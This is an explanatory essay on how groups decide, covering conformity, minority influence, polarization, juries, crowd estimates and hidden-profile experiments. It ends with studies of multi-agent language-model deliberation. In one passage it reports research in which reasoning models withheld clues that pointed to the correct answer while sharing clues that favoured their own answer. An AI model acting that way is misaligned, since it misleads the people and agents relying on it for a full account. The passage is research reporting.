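*Casting votes of antecedents play a key role in successful sequential decision-making* sets out a more general rule for people who are not equally reliable. A speaker should weight each earlier answer that carries information by the logarithm of the odds that the person giving it is right, weight her own answer the same way, and choose the answer with the larger total. Joan, who has read the quotation and is right 95% of the time, has odds of 19 to 1. A colleague who is right 60% of the time has odds of 1.5 to 1. By this rule, Joan should give way only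 if at least eight such colleagues, judging independently, disagree with her.

The rule assumes she knows how reliable everyone is, including herself. If she underrates herself, she will fall silent too early and think she is being reasonable.

### Minorities that persist

In 1969 the psychologist Serge Moscovici and two colleagues reversed Asch's arrangement by making the confederates the minority. Groups of six women named the colours of blue slides that varied in brightness, and two confederates in each group called every slide green. The other four women said "green" in 8.4% of their answers, and about a third of them said it at least once. When the confederates said "green" only two thirds of the time, the figure was 1.25%, compared with 0.25% in groups without confederates. Moscovici concluded that a minority gains influence by being consistent, because others take this as a sign of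 conviction.

In a follow-up, participants classified shades between blue and green. Those who had heard the minority called more of the shades green, even if they had stuck to "blue" in public. Moscovici built a theory on this contrast between public answers and private judgements. As Bond and Smith summarise it, he argued that majorities produce public compliance while people privately keep their first opinion. He thought minorities could change what people privately believe.

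The experiment gives only limited support to the idea that a correct minority can persuade others. Its 8% effect is small compared with Asch's 37%. More importantly, the slides were blue, so the minority's persistence swayed some people towards a false answer. Persistence would presumably help dissenters whether they were right or wrong.

### When one correct member is enough

Researchers test whether being right gives a minority an advantage by asking members for their answers before the discussion and comparing these with the group's final answer. They then look for the rule, called a social decision scheme, that best links the members' answers to the group's. Laughlin's patterns are rules of this kind, ranging from "truth wins" on algebra problems to "majority wins" on judgemental tasks.

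The rule makes an enormous difference. Take a group of five in which each member has a 30% chance of finding the right answer alone:

| What the group needs in order to adopt the right answer | How often it does |
|---|---|
| One member who has it ("truth wins") | 83% |
| Two members who have it ("truth-supported wins") | 47% |
| Three members who have it ("majority wins") | 16% |

The first group is much better than its average member and the third is much worse, although the people in them are equally able. This is why Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer (1996), in *Bias in Judgment*, found no simple answer to whether groups are more biased than individuals. Their analysis suggests that the answer depends most on how a group combines its members' judgements.

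*Collective Versus Individual Induction* (Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead, 1991) compared groups of four with four people working separately to work out a hidden rule from examples. Groups did only as well as the second-best individual at recognising the correct rule, but they matched the best individual at rejecting rules that the examples had already disproved. This is probably because one counterexample is enough to refute a rule, whereas no number of matching examples quite proves one. If so, a lone group member might find it easier to stop a wrong answer than to establish a right one.

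When members can't prove much, groups mostly follow the majority. In *Collective Cognition in Humans*, groups reconstructed a sentence after each member had tried it alone. The groups chose the majority's word 129 times and a minority's word 11 times. Those 11 choices were the only category in which groups did no better than individuals.

### Arguments against confidence

When a group solves a problem with a provable answer, its members might have been persuaded by arguments, or they might have followed whoever sounded most certain. *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (Trouche, Sander and Mercier, 2014) reports four experiments designed to distinguish these explanations.

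In one of their puzzles, Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, who is unmarried, and if she isn't, Paul, who is married, is looking at her. Most people answer that it is impossible to tell, because they haven't been told whether Linda is married.

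In an online experiment, 166 people gave the usual wrong answer to a puzzle and then read a short argument for the right one, written by another participant. Because the argument was written, tone of voice and facial expression could not influence them. After reading it, 39% changed their minds, and nearly all of those could then explain why. People who had been very sure of the wrong answer were as likely to change as those who had been less sure. When the researchers tried the same argument on a reworded puzzle to which it no longer applied, only one of 26 people accepted it. The 19 people who had understood the original puzzle from the start read an argument for the wrong answer, and none of them switched.

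They then had Swiss students discuss the original puzzle in groups of three to five. Eleven of the groups they analysed included at least one person who had solved it alone, and all eleven adopted the right answer. In five of these, a single member persuaded others who all agreed on the wrong answer. In four of the eleven, somebody with the wrong answer had been more confident than anyone with the right one. Results were similar for French ten-year-olds on two arithmetic problems, with the right answer prevailing in 14 of the 15 groups in which somebody had it.

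A third problem, about a stamp collector's purchases and sales, had a different result. Eight of 13 groups adopted the right answer, but confident children with the wrong answer often persuaded their group. The problem required only adding and subtracting the sums in turn, and the children who had done this gave sound reasons but did not always persuade their group. Trouche and colleagues suggest that these children found it hard to contradict a confident classmate whose answer seemed obvious.

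Trouche and colleagues also cite findings that fit their argument less well. In 1997, Paul Zarnoth and Janet Sniezek gave pairs of people easy mathematical problems. The more confident partner was right in 24 pairs, all of which adopted that partner's answer, and wrong in 12, seven of which adopted the wrong answer. In 2013, Nicholas Aramovich and James Larson found that the only person in a group with the right answer sometimes never mentioned it, because they were not confident enough. Trouche and colleagues reply that people can pick a right answer by luck on a multiple-choice test, and that nobody should expect a lucky guesser to persuade anyone. In their own experiments, they counted an answer as correct only if the person could justify it. Their results are therefore good evidence that people recognise a sound argument, but weak evidence that a correct hunch will survive discussion,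 such as an engineer's feeling that a roof looks wrong before she can say why.

The right answer seems to spread through discussion. In *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, Claidière, Trouche and Mercier gave large groups a problem with a counterintuitive answer. The right answer spread when people could argue about it, but spread little or not at all when they could only show one another their answers. Asch's participants, too, could only state their answers, and could not argue or measure the lines.

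### The jury's first majority

Jurors can seldom prove anything to one another, even after days of argument. In the 1960s, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel used interviews to reconstruct the first ballots of 225 American juries. When the first ballot produced a majority, the jury reached that majority's verdict about nine times in ten. According to *A Jury of One*, they concluded that deliberation did not play a significant part in deciding cases.

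The figure alone does not show that majorities pressure dissenters, because a majority could prevail in most trials without doing so. First votes depend heavily on the strength of the evidence, as *Juror First Votes in Criminal Trials* found from data on about 3,000 jurors. If the evidence is strong, most jurors will start on the same side, and a doubter who listens to the others may change their mind for good reasons.

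Some dissenters, though, go along with the majority without being persuaded. In *A Jury of One*, Waters and Hans asked nearly 3,500 jurors what verdict they would have reached alone. *Criminal jury verdicts aren't really unanimous* (2013), a summary of the study, reports that in 38% of juries at least one juror privately disagreed with the result. Only about 6% of criminal juries fail to reach a verdict, so a juror who disagrees is much more likely to go along than to block the decision. Private disagreement was somewhat more common when the jury had voted early. The summary suggests that jurors then settle into camps, and a dissenter feels outvoted instead of convinced.

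Minorities on juries occasionally win. *Hung Juries Are They a Problem* compares some real trials with the film *Twelve Angry Men*, in which one juror gradually persuades eleven others to acquit. More than 12% of the trials that began with a large majority for conviction ended in acquittal. Nobody knows how many of those acquittals were correct, or how many of the jurors who gave in at other trials had been right.

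### Which questions favour a correct minority

Laughlin's conditions imply that whether someone can prove an answer depends partly on the listeners. Trouche and colleagues discuss an experiment in which 13-year-olds had to understand the difference between ordinary and angular speed, which they had probably never met. Discussion left them further from the right answer, perhaps because the wrong one had better arguments given what they knew. A correct minority is therefore most likely to prevail when a problem is hard to solve but easy to check, and the other members know enough to check it. *The more the merrier* adds that each new member makes it more likely that somebody has the answer, but the group may do worse as it grows if most members can't recognise that answer.

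Many important decisions lack such a check. Forecasts, diagnoses from incomplete symptoms and verdicts on conflicting testimony have right answers, but a person who has the right answer often can't prove it in time. She might do better to look for someone who shares her doubt before the meeting. Judging by Asch's evidence, having an ally would make her much less likely to back down. On questions like Laughlin's vocabulary items, two correct members also often persuade a group that one could not.

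## Whether discussion pushes a group further the way it already leans

When nobody can prove an answer, discussion still changes people's opinions, and it often moves a group away from the average of its members' initial views. In 1961 James Stoner, a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave people written dilemmas, such as whether an engineer should leave a secure job for a better-paid one at a new company that might fail. Each person named the lowest chance of success at which they would recommend the riskier option. They then discussed the dilemmas in groups until they agreed, and the groups generally accepted worse odds than their average member had accepted alone.

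Psychologists called this the risky shift, but on some dilemmas discussion made groups more cautious. Both results are examples of group polarization, the tendency of a group to end a discussion further in the direction it leaned at the start. In 1969 Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni showed that it extends beyond risk. French secondary-school students rated statements about President de Gaulle and about Americans, discussed them until they agreed, and then rated them again alone. They started out mildly favourable to de Gaulle and mildly unfavourable to Americans, and both attitudes were stronger after the discussion. According to a summary by EBSCO, Moscovici and Zavalloni found that polarization is likely when people feel personally involved in the subject, which few would when judging the lines in Asch's experiments.

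A group can polarize even when all its members lean the same way. The term "group polarization" can mislead because it suggests two camps moving apart.

A group's average can move further the way it already leans without anyone becoming more extreme. Suppose the roof committee rates the garden from −3 to +3. Four members give it +2 and Joan gives it −3, so the average is +1. If Joan gives in and changes her rating to +2, the average rises to +2. The group has polarized by this measure, but the only change is that it lost Joan's objection.

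Comparing the result with the middle member's opinion avoids this problem, since the committee's middle rating is +2 both before and after Joan gives in. Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (2000), in *Deliberating About Dollars*, made that comparison for more than 500 mock juries deciding how much money to award. The juries' awards were systematically higher than the amount their middle juror had favoured beforehand. The researchers proposed that this happened because arguments for a higher award have a built-in advantage over arguments for a lower one.

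### Comparison with others, or a lopsided stock of arguments

One explanation of group polarization is that people compare themselves with others and want to lean at least as far in whatever direction the group admires. A committee member who thinks of herself as unusually fond of greenery discovers that the others are just as fond of it. She becomes more enthusiastic so that she can remain among the keenest, even though she has learned nothing about the roof under discussion.

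The other explanation is that members pool arguments that mostly favour one side. Suppose there are six arguments for a proposal and three against, all equally strong, divided among three people so that each knows two for and one against, with no overlap. Each person starts with a balance of +1. Once they have shared everything, each knows all nine arguments, and the balance is +3. All three now favour the proposal more strongly, though nobody has weighed any argument wrongly.

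They are also right to be more confident if the arguments are independent pieces of evidence. Suppose the odds start even and each argument doubles the odds on the side it supports. Each member begins at 2 to 1 in favour, a probability of 67%. After the discussion, the odds are

2⁶ ÷ 2³ = 8 to 1, or 89%.

Two thirds of the arguments each person knows are favourable both before and after the discussion, but six favourable arguments out of nine justify more confidence than two out of three.

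Even if all three members reason perfectly, an outsider who polls them after the discussion could read too much into their agreement. Each would report odds of 8 to 1, and if the outsider treated these as independent judgements, he would multiply them and get 512 to 1. Before the discussion, each would have reported 2 to 1, and multiplying those odds gives the correct figure of 8 to 1.

Real discussions differ from this example in several ways. If two of the six favourable arguments make the same point in different words, the group counts that point twice. If only outsiders know three more arguments against the proposal, the full balance is zero, and the members have moved further from it by honestly pooling what they know. Arguments also differ in strength, and Joan's point about wet soil should outweigh any number of remarks about benches. Finally, the members may not share everything they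 know.

Both explanations predict the same result for a group that leans one way, so *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* tested them on groups divided into two camps of similar size. If people mainly compare themselves with their own side, discussion should widen the gap between the camps. If they respond to arguments, the gap should narrow, because each camp hears reasons it had not considered. The paper reports that the gap narrowed greatly in two experiments with 455 students. The usual polarization also appeared, but it was much smaller.

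That result favours arguments, though it does not rule out some effect of comparison. *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization* defends the view that arguments alone are enough to explain the shift. It responds to Glenn Sanders and Robert Baron, who had proposed in 1977 that comparison motivates people to shift and arguments make the shift easier. Daniel Isenberg's 1986 review of the experiments concluded that both processes occur and that arguments usually have the larger effect. Macmillan's *Group Decision Making*, a textbook chapter, still presents both explanations as having held up over time.

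Repetition also seems to contribute to the shift. Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) varied how often group members spoke about an issue and how often they heard others speak about it. Stating an opinion repeatedly made it more extreme, particularly in groups whose members reused one another's arguments. Repeating an argument does not make it stronger, so this part of the shift is not learning.

### Like-minded groups in Colorado

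Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, tested the effect on live political questions. They recruited 63 people from two Colorado cities, mostly liberal Boulder and mostly conservative Colorado Springs. Small groups from each city discussed global warming, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions, and the researchers compared members' opinions before and after. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative.

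The later account, *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (2010), reports that opinions within each camp also became significantly less diverse, even when people stated them anonymously. The participants had therefore probably changed their minds rather than just being polite to the group, so a secret ballot after the discussion would have missed some of the earlier disagreement.

It is harder to say whether these people had learned anything. On any factual point that divides the two cities, such as how much warming to expect, at most one of them can have moved towards the truth. But each may have reasoned well from what its own members knew, as the three people with nine arguments did. In *Knowledge through social networks*, Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2024) simulated agents whose only goal was accuracy, and these polarized too. This was partly because they judged sources in a common way,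 trusting them more when they said what the agents already believed. The effect grew with the size of the network. Two communities' views can therefore diverge without bad faith or a wish to fit in.

### Discussion with balanced briefing

The political scientist James Fishkin devised deliberative polls, which change both who takes part in a discussion and what they hear. The organisers invite a random sample of the population and send them briefing material that presents several sides. Participants meet in mixed groups with moderators and put questions to experts. They fill in the same questionnaire before and after, and do not have to agree on anything. If groups polarize because they hear mostly one side's arguments, this design should reduce polarization.

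The results of one such event, America in One Room, fit that expectation. *DeliberationBench* (2026) confirms an earlier finding that deliberative polls narrowed the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican. The same study analysed 4,088 conversations in which people discussed deliberative-poll questions with a language model. Opinions tended to shift in the same directions as in the polls, but the study found no evidence that the conversations brought the parties closer together. A narrower gap between parties does not strictly rule out group polarization, since a whole sample can move further the way it leaned while its two halves converge, as happened with the students in the evenly split groups.

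A deliberative poll has so many parts that it is difficult to say how much the discussion itself contributes. In *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues tested this with an experiment inside a poll in New Haven, Connecticut. Half the participants first discussed whether to expand the local airport, and the other half first discussed whether neighbouring towns should share tax revenue. Partway through, the researchers compared people who had discussed a topic with people who had only prepared for it. Discussion had a much larger effect on opinions about revenue sharing, which few people had thought about, than on opinions about the airport, which residents had argued over for years.

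Mixed membership may not be essential. *The Empty Chair* (2025) cites recent work in which like-minded groups became less extreme when the discussion had a suitable structure. If that holds up, the Colorado result describes unstructured discussion among like-minded people, and a group that cannot recruit opponents could still avoid becoming more extreme by changing how it structures its discussion.

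### Crowds that see one another's estimates

Questions with numerical answers let researchers check whether people who influence one another end up closer to the truth. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students in Zurich questions such as how long the border between Switzerland and Italy is. The students sat in separate cubicles, in sessions of 12, and answered each question five times. Between answers they saw either the group's average, everyone's individual estimates, or nothing. They earned money for getting close to the truth, but not for agreeing with one another.

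After the students saw other people's estimates, their answers moved closer together and they became more confident, but the group's accuracy did not improve significantly. The truth also tended to end up near the edge of the range of answers, so the narrow range would have misled anyone who took it as a sign of expertise.

Lorenz and colleagues present this as damage to the crowd's wisdom, but their results also imply that the individual students improved. They cite a theorem that relates a group's error to its members' errors:

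squared error of the average = average squared error of the members − spread of their estimates.

Suppose wet soil weighs 180 kilograms per square metre, and two neighbours guess 100 and 300. Their average of 200 is off by 20, which gives a squared error of 400. Their individual squared errors are 6,400 and 14,400, which average 10,400, and the variance of their guesses is 10,000. If both now adopt 200, the variance falls to zero and the group's squared error is still 400, but each neighbour's guess is much closer to the truth. So when the variance shrinks and the group's error stays the same, the members must have moved closer to the truth on average. But an outsider can no longer see from their disagreement how little they knew.

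Other experiments have found that the group becomes more accurate too. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2014) cites one from 2005 in which both statistical feedback and arguments improved accuracy. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, tried to reconcile such results by reanalysing four experiments with 2,885 participants. They observe that interaction gives some people more influence than others. This tends to help when a few of the first guesses are enormous. In Zurich, for example, the average first guess for the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006 was 838, while the true number was 198 and half the students had guessed 170 or less. An influential member is unlikely to be one of the few who guessed far too high, so following that person can be more accurate than taking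 the simple average. Without such extreme guesses, concentrating influence tends to make the group less accurate.

Joshua Becker and colleagues tested whether a crowd's answers can still improve when all its members share a political leaning. They asked groups of only Republicans or only Democrats factual questions on partisan topics, such as how much unemployment had changed under President Obama. Participants saw the answers of others in their group and could revise their own. George Washington University's *Echo Chambers May Not Be as Dangerous as You Think* (2019) reports that individual beliefs became 35% more accurate. The two parties' answers also moved closer together, although neither had seen the other's.

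Becker's participants exchanged numbers, while the Colorado groups exchanged arguments about policy, so the seemingly opposite results come from very different tasks. Becker cautioned that his participants were motivated to be accurate, and that a group trying to stir up controversy might behave differently. *Collective wisdom in polarized groups* concludes that even for factual estimates, whether such groups benefit depends heavily on the context.

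The way people express their judgments to one another also matters. *Probabilistic social learning improves the public's judgments of news veracity* found that people judging whether news stories were true improved more if they shared probabilities than if they shared only yes-or-no answers. The benefit extended across party lines. A probability shows how unsure a member is, while a plain "yes" looks the same whether she is 55% or 95% confident.

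### Telling learning from loss

On a question of fact that can be checked later, a shift in a group's opinion is learning if it brought the group closer to the truth. Until then, the best evidence is what the members heard. A shift is probably an improvement if it follows new and independent information, even if it leaves everyone more extreme, but not if it follows repetition or the discovery that everyone else is keen. To tell the difference, a group needs a record of each member's opinion before the discussion and of the reasons that changed it. If a committee goes from lukewarm to enthusiastic about a roof garden and nobody can name anything new they learned, it has reason to go back to its first opinions.

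Piet's objection can't be checked that way. If he comes to care less about neighbours in arrears after an evening with four people who love gardens, he may have reflected or been worn down. Either way, minutes that report only the final opinions leave out the range of priorities the members brought to the meeting. The same applies when people shift towards the majority after a language model mediates between them.

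### Groups of language models

*Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of group polarization in language models, adapted from Moscovici and Zavalloni's procedure. The researchers assigned four agents opinions of 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a scale from −3 to +3, an average of +1.5, and had them discuss a question until they agreed. Each agent then gave its own rating again. Over 24 runs with three models, the average moved by −0.09, which is too small to distinguish from no change. In 21 of the runs the agents compromised, with a final average between 1 and 2.

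Liu and colleagues then added instructions that theories of polarization suggest would produce a shift. Telling agents to say what they really thought made the discussions two and a half times as long, but the ratings stayed near the middle. Telling them that they cared about the question produced no clear increase in polarization either, although involvement mattered in the French experiment.

The argument-based explanation predicts this. Four agents running on the same model have much the same arguments available, whatever ratings they start with, so discussion gives each of them few new ones. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) found that groups of language models began with about a third of the diversity of human groups. The human groups converged as they talked, while the models' opinions stayed where they were or spread out slightly.

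The test by Liu and colleagues has limits. The agents' opinions were assigned, one agent was already at the top of the scale, and the results varied with the wording of the prompts. Every group also leaned the same way, which is a problem because models can have a bias of their own. In *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs* (2025), populations of agents drifted towards agreeing with a statement whether it was worded positively or negatively. In a group that began in favour, this drift would look just like group polarization, so a convincing test needs groups that start on each side.

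In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) gave six models moral dilemmas and asked how acceptable it would be to harm one person directly in order to help more people. Every model found this more acceptable after discussion with one or two copies of itself than when it answered alone. Their answers did not change significantly when the harm was indirect. But the study compared groups with single agents, and did not test whether each group moved further in the direction it initially leaned. The shift may be closer to the rise in the mock juries' awards, which occurred because one side's arguments had an advantage.

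*Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) offers a possible explanation for such shifts. In some model families, a group's opinion moved outside the range of its members' starting opinions, which compromise alone cannot produce. The study attributes this to an underlying position that pulls on an agent throughout the discussion and can differ from the opinion the agent first gives. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) similarly attributes biased agreement to individual bias combined with conformity, and found that mixing different agents reduced it.

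According to *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026), some studies report human-like polarization when agents interact in networks. But in at least one other experiment, networked agents split into camps only after the researchers prompted them to favour information that confirmed their beliefs.

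## Whether groups find out what only one member knows

In the earlier example of group polarization, three people pooled nine arguments and became more confident, because each person's arguments leaned the same way as the full set. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985), the psychologists Stasser and Titus considered a case where each person's arguments lean the opposite way from the full set. Seven arguments favour option A and four favour option B, and all are equally strong. Each of three people knows all four arguments for B but only three for A, one that everyone knows and two that nobody else does. Each therefore prefers B, by four arguments to three. If they told one another everything they knew, they would prefer A, by seven to four.

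Psychologists call a situation a hidden profile when the facts every group member knows favour a wrong option, but the group could identify the right one by pooling the facts that only single members know.

### Dissenters who do not know that they dissent

Li, Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, present HiddenBench, a collection of 65 hidden profiles for testing language models. In one of them, four village leaders must choose an evacuation site. They can reach West City over a bridge, East Town through a tunnel, and North Hill by a driveway or on foot. In shortened form, the other facts are:

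| Fact | Who knows it |
|---|---|
| Hotels in West City are ready and have supplies | everyone |
| East Town offers shelter and volunteers | everyone |
| The school on North Hill is usable but lacks privacy | everyone |
| A mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill | everyone |
| The river is just below the bridge | leader 1 |
| A dam upstream is about to release water | leader 2 |
| A supply truck was heading for the tunnel | leader 3 |
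| A massive fire is blocking the supply truck | leader 4 |

The driveway to North Hill is the only safe way out, although North Hill looks like the worst choice based on what everyone knows. Water from the dam will raise a river that already almost reaches the bridge, and the fire has stopped a truck that was on its way to the tunnel.

In a hidden profile, the member whose knowledge is lost often does not realize that it counts against the group's choice. Ruling out the bridge takes two facts, and ruling out the tunnel takes two more. Leader 3 knows only that a truck was on its way, and so has no reason to object to East Town. Joan, by contrast, knew that she disagreed with the rest of the roof committee.

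The roof committee could have failed in this way too. Suppose Joan knew only that the wet soil weighs 180 kilograms per square metre, and the treasurer knew only that the roof can bear 150. Neither would doubt the roof, so a secret ballot would reveal no objections. The chair could sincerely ask for objections to the contractor's figures and hear nothing, and the minutes could accurately record that everyone thought the roof was strong enough. Every opinion would be represented, but the group would still miss that the soil was too heavy for the roof. Protecting dissenters would not help, because there would be none.

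### The best candidate loses

Stasser and Titus tested their idea on university students, who had to choose among three invented candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight attributes that other students had rated as good, while B and C had four each. Each of the three also had four bad attributes. After reading the descriptions, the students met in groups of four to pick a candidate. In some groups, every member read the full descriptions. In others, each member read all of A's bad attributes but only two of his good ones, a different two for each person. In one version of this, each member also read all of B's good attributes and only one of his bad ones.

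Of the 18 groups with full descriptions, 15 chose A, compared with only 7 of the 38 groups with divided facts that reached this stage. In the version that favoured B, A's support among members fell from 25% before the discussion to 20% after it, and B's rose from 61% to 75%, even though the researchers had told everyone that other members might have information they lacked. After the discussion, students in the groups with divided facts remembered more of the winner's good points than before, although most of them had read those points at the start.

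Each of the seven groups that chose A included at least two members who had preferred him from the start. As in Laughlin's judgemental tasks, the candidate with the most initial supporters usually won.

Stasser and Titus called A the best candidate, meaning only that the available facts favoured him. They did not claim that choosing him was correct, so his few supporters cannot strictly be called correct dissenters. But most students who saw all the facts preferred him, so the groups whose members each saw only some of the facts probably made a choice those members would have rejected had they known more. That is a loss even on a question of value.

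Lu, Yuan and McLeod confirmed the pattern in a 2012 meta-analysis of 65 later studies. Groups mentioned more shared than unshared facts, by about two standard deviations. Groups with a hidden profile were about eight times less likely to find the solution than groups in which everyone had full information.

Discussing facts that every member already knows seems to do little to improve a group's decisions. In *Information pooling*, Winquist and Larson (1998) asked groups of three to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups talked more about what everyone knew, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

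### Why shared facts dominate

Part of the explanation is arithmetic. A fact that four people know has four chances of coming up, while a fact that one person knows has only one. Suppose each member mentions any fact they know with probability 0.3, independently of the others. A shared fact then comes up with probability

1 − 0.7⁴ = 0.76,

and an unshared fact with probability 0.30. Nobody in this calculation is biased or afraid to speak.

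The village leaders need all four of their unshared facts, and the probability that all four come up is 0.3⁴, or less than 1%. If the leaders instead mentioned each fact with probability 0.8, almost every shared fact would come up, but the chance of hearing all four unshared ones would still be only 41%.

Larger groups make the imbalance worse. If each of seven members mentions a fact they know with probability 0.3, a shared fact comes up 92% of the time and an unshared one still only 30%. More time should help. If each of the four leaders gets a second, equally good chance to mention each fact, the chance that an unshared fact comes up rises from 30% to 51%, and the chance for a shared one from 76% to 94%. In practice, people may spend the extra time repeating themselves. Others may approve of the repetition, since Gwen Wittenbaum and colleagues suggested in 1999 that people think better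 of someone who tells them facts they already know.

People's first preferences also make them less likely to mention facts against their favourite. Stasser and Titus thought that members remember supporting facts more easily and feel they should argue for their favourite. Suppose all four members of a group favour the wrong option, and each mentions a fact that supports it with probability 0.4 and a fact that contradicts it with probability 0.1. A supporting fact that they all know then comes up 87% of the time, compared with 10% for a contradicting fact that only one of them knows.

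Tobias Greitemeyer and Stefan Schulz-Hardt argued in 2003 that people also discount facts that contradict their first preference. A member who favours option B may hear one of option A's advantages and decide that it is unimportant. So a group could share every fact and still choose wrongly.

The best remedy probably depends on whether a group fails to discuss information or fails to process it. Schulz-Hardt and Mojzisch (2012) separate these two steps in *How to achieve synergy in group decision making*, and argue that a group has to get both right. Listing each member's facts would help if those facts never came up, but might do little if people had already made up their minds. In that case, it may be better to collect the facts before anyone names a favourite. Disagreement before the discussion can also help, though it did not in Stasser and Titus's experiment when they split the members'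 initial support between candidates B and C.

Groups may also overlook fewer unshared facts if they believe their task has a provable answer. Stasser and Stewart tested this idea with a murder mystery in *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups*. The idea is reasonable, because people who think they are solving a puzzle, rather than comparing opinions, have a reason to look for missing facts instead of stopping once they agree.

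### Language models with divided facts

To build HiddenBench, Li and colleagues wrote three tasks, adapted five from studies of people, and had the model GPT-4.1 write 200 more. They kept 57 of these 200. In each of the 57, GPT-4.1 agents chose correctly at least 80% of the time when they had all the facts, and at most 20% of the time when they had only the shared facts and their own private ones. If a group chooses wrongly after discussing one of these tasks, the task is therefore unlikely to have been too hard.

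They then tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta. After discussion, agents that each started with only some of the facts chose correctly 30.1% of the time on average, compared with 80.7% for single agents given all the facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, at 67%. GPT-5 Nano gained nothing from discussion. Neither a model's size nor its skill at solving the tasks on its own reliably predicted how well a group of its agents would do.

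For three of the tasks, Li and colleagues also recruited people, in groups of four that chatted online for 15 minutes. The results were:

| | Before discussion | After discussion | With all the facts from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 agents | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

The people's 38.5% shouldn't be compared with the models' 30.1%, because the models' figure covers all 65 tasks. On the same three tasks, discussion closed 54% of the gap between divided and full information for people, and 31% for GPT-4.1. Three tasks allow only a rough comparison, but GPT-4.1 seems to have the same weakness as people, more severely.

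Larger groups generally did worse. Discussion raised GPT-4.1's accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three, but by less than one point in groups of seven. One would expect this from the sampling formula, since each extra agent brings another fact the group needs. But the decline was uneven, with groups of six gaining 20 points and groups of five only 6, and Li and colleagues had just five tasks for each of the larger sizes. Longer discussions did not solve the problem either. Accuracy on the three original tasks rose from 11% after five rounds to 23% after fifteen, then fell to 13% after twenty, though the drop may be partly chance.

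The instructions probably account for some of the failure. Li and colleagues did not tell the agents that their facts might differ, and asked them to keep each message to one or two sentences. When they did tell GPT-4.1 agents this, accuracy on the three tasks rose to 37%. Asking the agents to share all their information raised it to 47%, still well below the 73% for agents that started with all the facts.

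### Newer models

Imel, Charradi and colleagues (2026), in *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong*, ran two-round HiddenBench discussions with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a newer model, with its reasoning mode switched off. Groups voted for the right answer 24.6% of the time, compared with 89.7% accuracy when the model had all the facts. A text-matching search of the agents' messages found only 1.7% of the private facts stated in full. The search may have missed paraphrases, but the results suggest that the discussions contained little useful evidence. When the researchers gave the model a full transcript and asked it to decide, it was right 25.6% of the time, compared with 35.9% when it had no notes at all.

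In *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on a hidden profile task in which an agent could reveal at most one private clue per round. Models that reason before answering tended to share clues that supported their own answers and withhold clues that pointed to the correct one. This resembles the advocacy that Stasser and Titus described in people.

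GPT-4o mini, an older model that does not reason in this way, was less likely than the stronger models to answer correctly once the group had enough evidence. But its groups shared the decisive clues more often and gained more from discussion. Mansuri and colleagues also measured how often agents yield to a stated majority, but an agent can withhold a useful clue without pressure from a majority.

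### Asking, and exchanging facts instead of opinions

The agents rarely try to find out what the others know. Li and colleagues found that the better models noticed when a fact was new to them and asked for missing information. In one discussion, an agent said, "Your point about the dam is new to me." Agents based on weaker models often agreed on an option before anyone had mentioned a private fact.

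Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate*, tested when it makes a difference for one agent to ask another for information. One agent had a manual listing a decision for each of 16 or 64 error codes, and the other knew which code had occurred. Messages had to be short. The pair answered all 100 cases correctly when the agent that knew the code asked about it first, and 74 when the agent with the manual had to send entries without knowing the code. Asking made no difference when both agents knew the code, or when the agent with the manual could compress all of it into one message.

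In the roof example, Joan may have a long quotation in her bag that nobody wants her to read aloud. The treasurer, who knows how much weight the roof can hold, could ask her what the soil weighs when wet. Joan would not mention that figure if she were only asked whether anyone objects, because to her it is just one of many numbers in the quotation.

Chu and Shen also show why members cannot always replace their facts with opinions. In their example, one agent knows which of two equally common connector types a customer ordered, and another knows which type arrived. Whichever type an agent knows about, it can only report a 50% chance that the connectors match, so exchanging probabilities doesn't help. If the agents exchange the types instead, they learn whether the connectors match. In a version with more attributes to compare, combining the agents' probabilities gave the right answer in 44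 of 60 cases, while passing on the facts did so in all 60.

In another task, three agents each had a separate reading from an unreliable sensor, and their probabilities were enough. Each reading was evidence about the answer by itself, so a suitable formula could combine the agents' probabilities without losing any information. Condorcet's voters are in a similar position, but the village leaders are not, because a fact about the truck reveals little about the tunnel until someone mentions the fire. Averaging people's separate estimates, which Sunstein prefers to discussion, would therefore fail for the village leaders even if every estimate were honest and sensible.

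### How far a structured discussion helps

Li and colleagues tried several procedures on 18 of their tasks:

| Procedure | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarises each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Exchange facts and doubts, then decide | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Each agent states everything it knows in the first round | 92.6% | 98.2% |

The last row suggests that these agents fail mainly because they do not share facts, since they usually reach the right answer once they have the facts. People who discount facts that contradict their first preference might be less likely to do so. Imel and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which a language model facilitator got human groups to share more information but did not improve their decisions.

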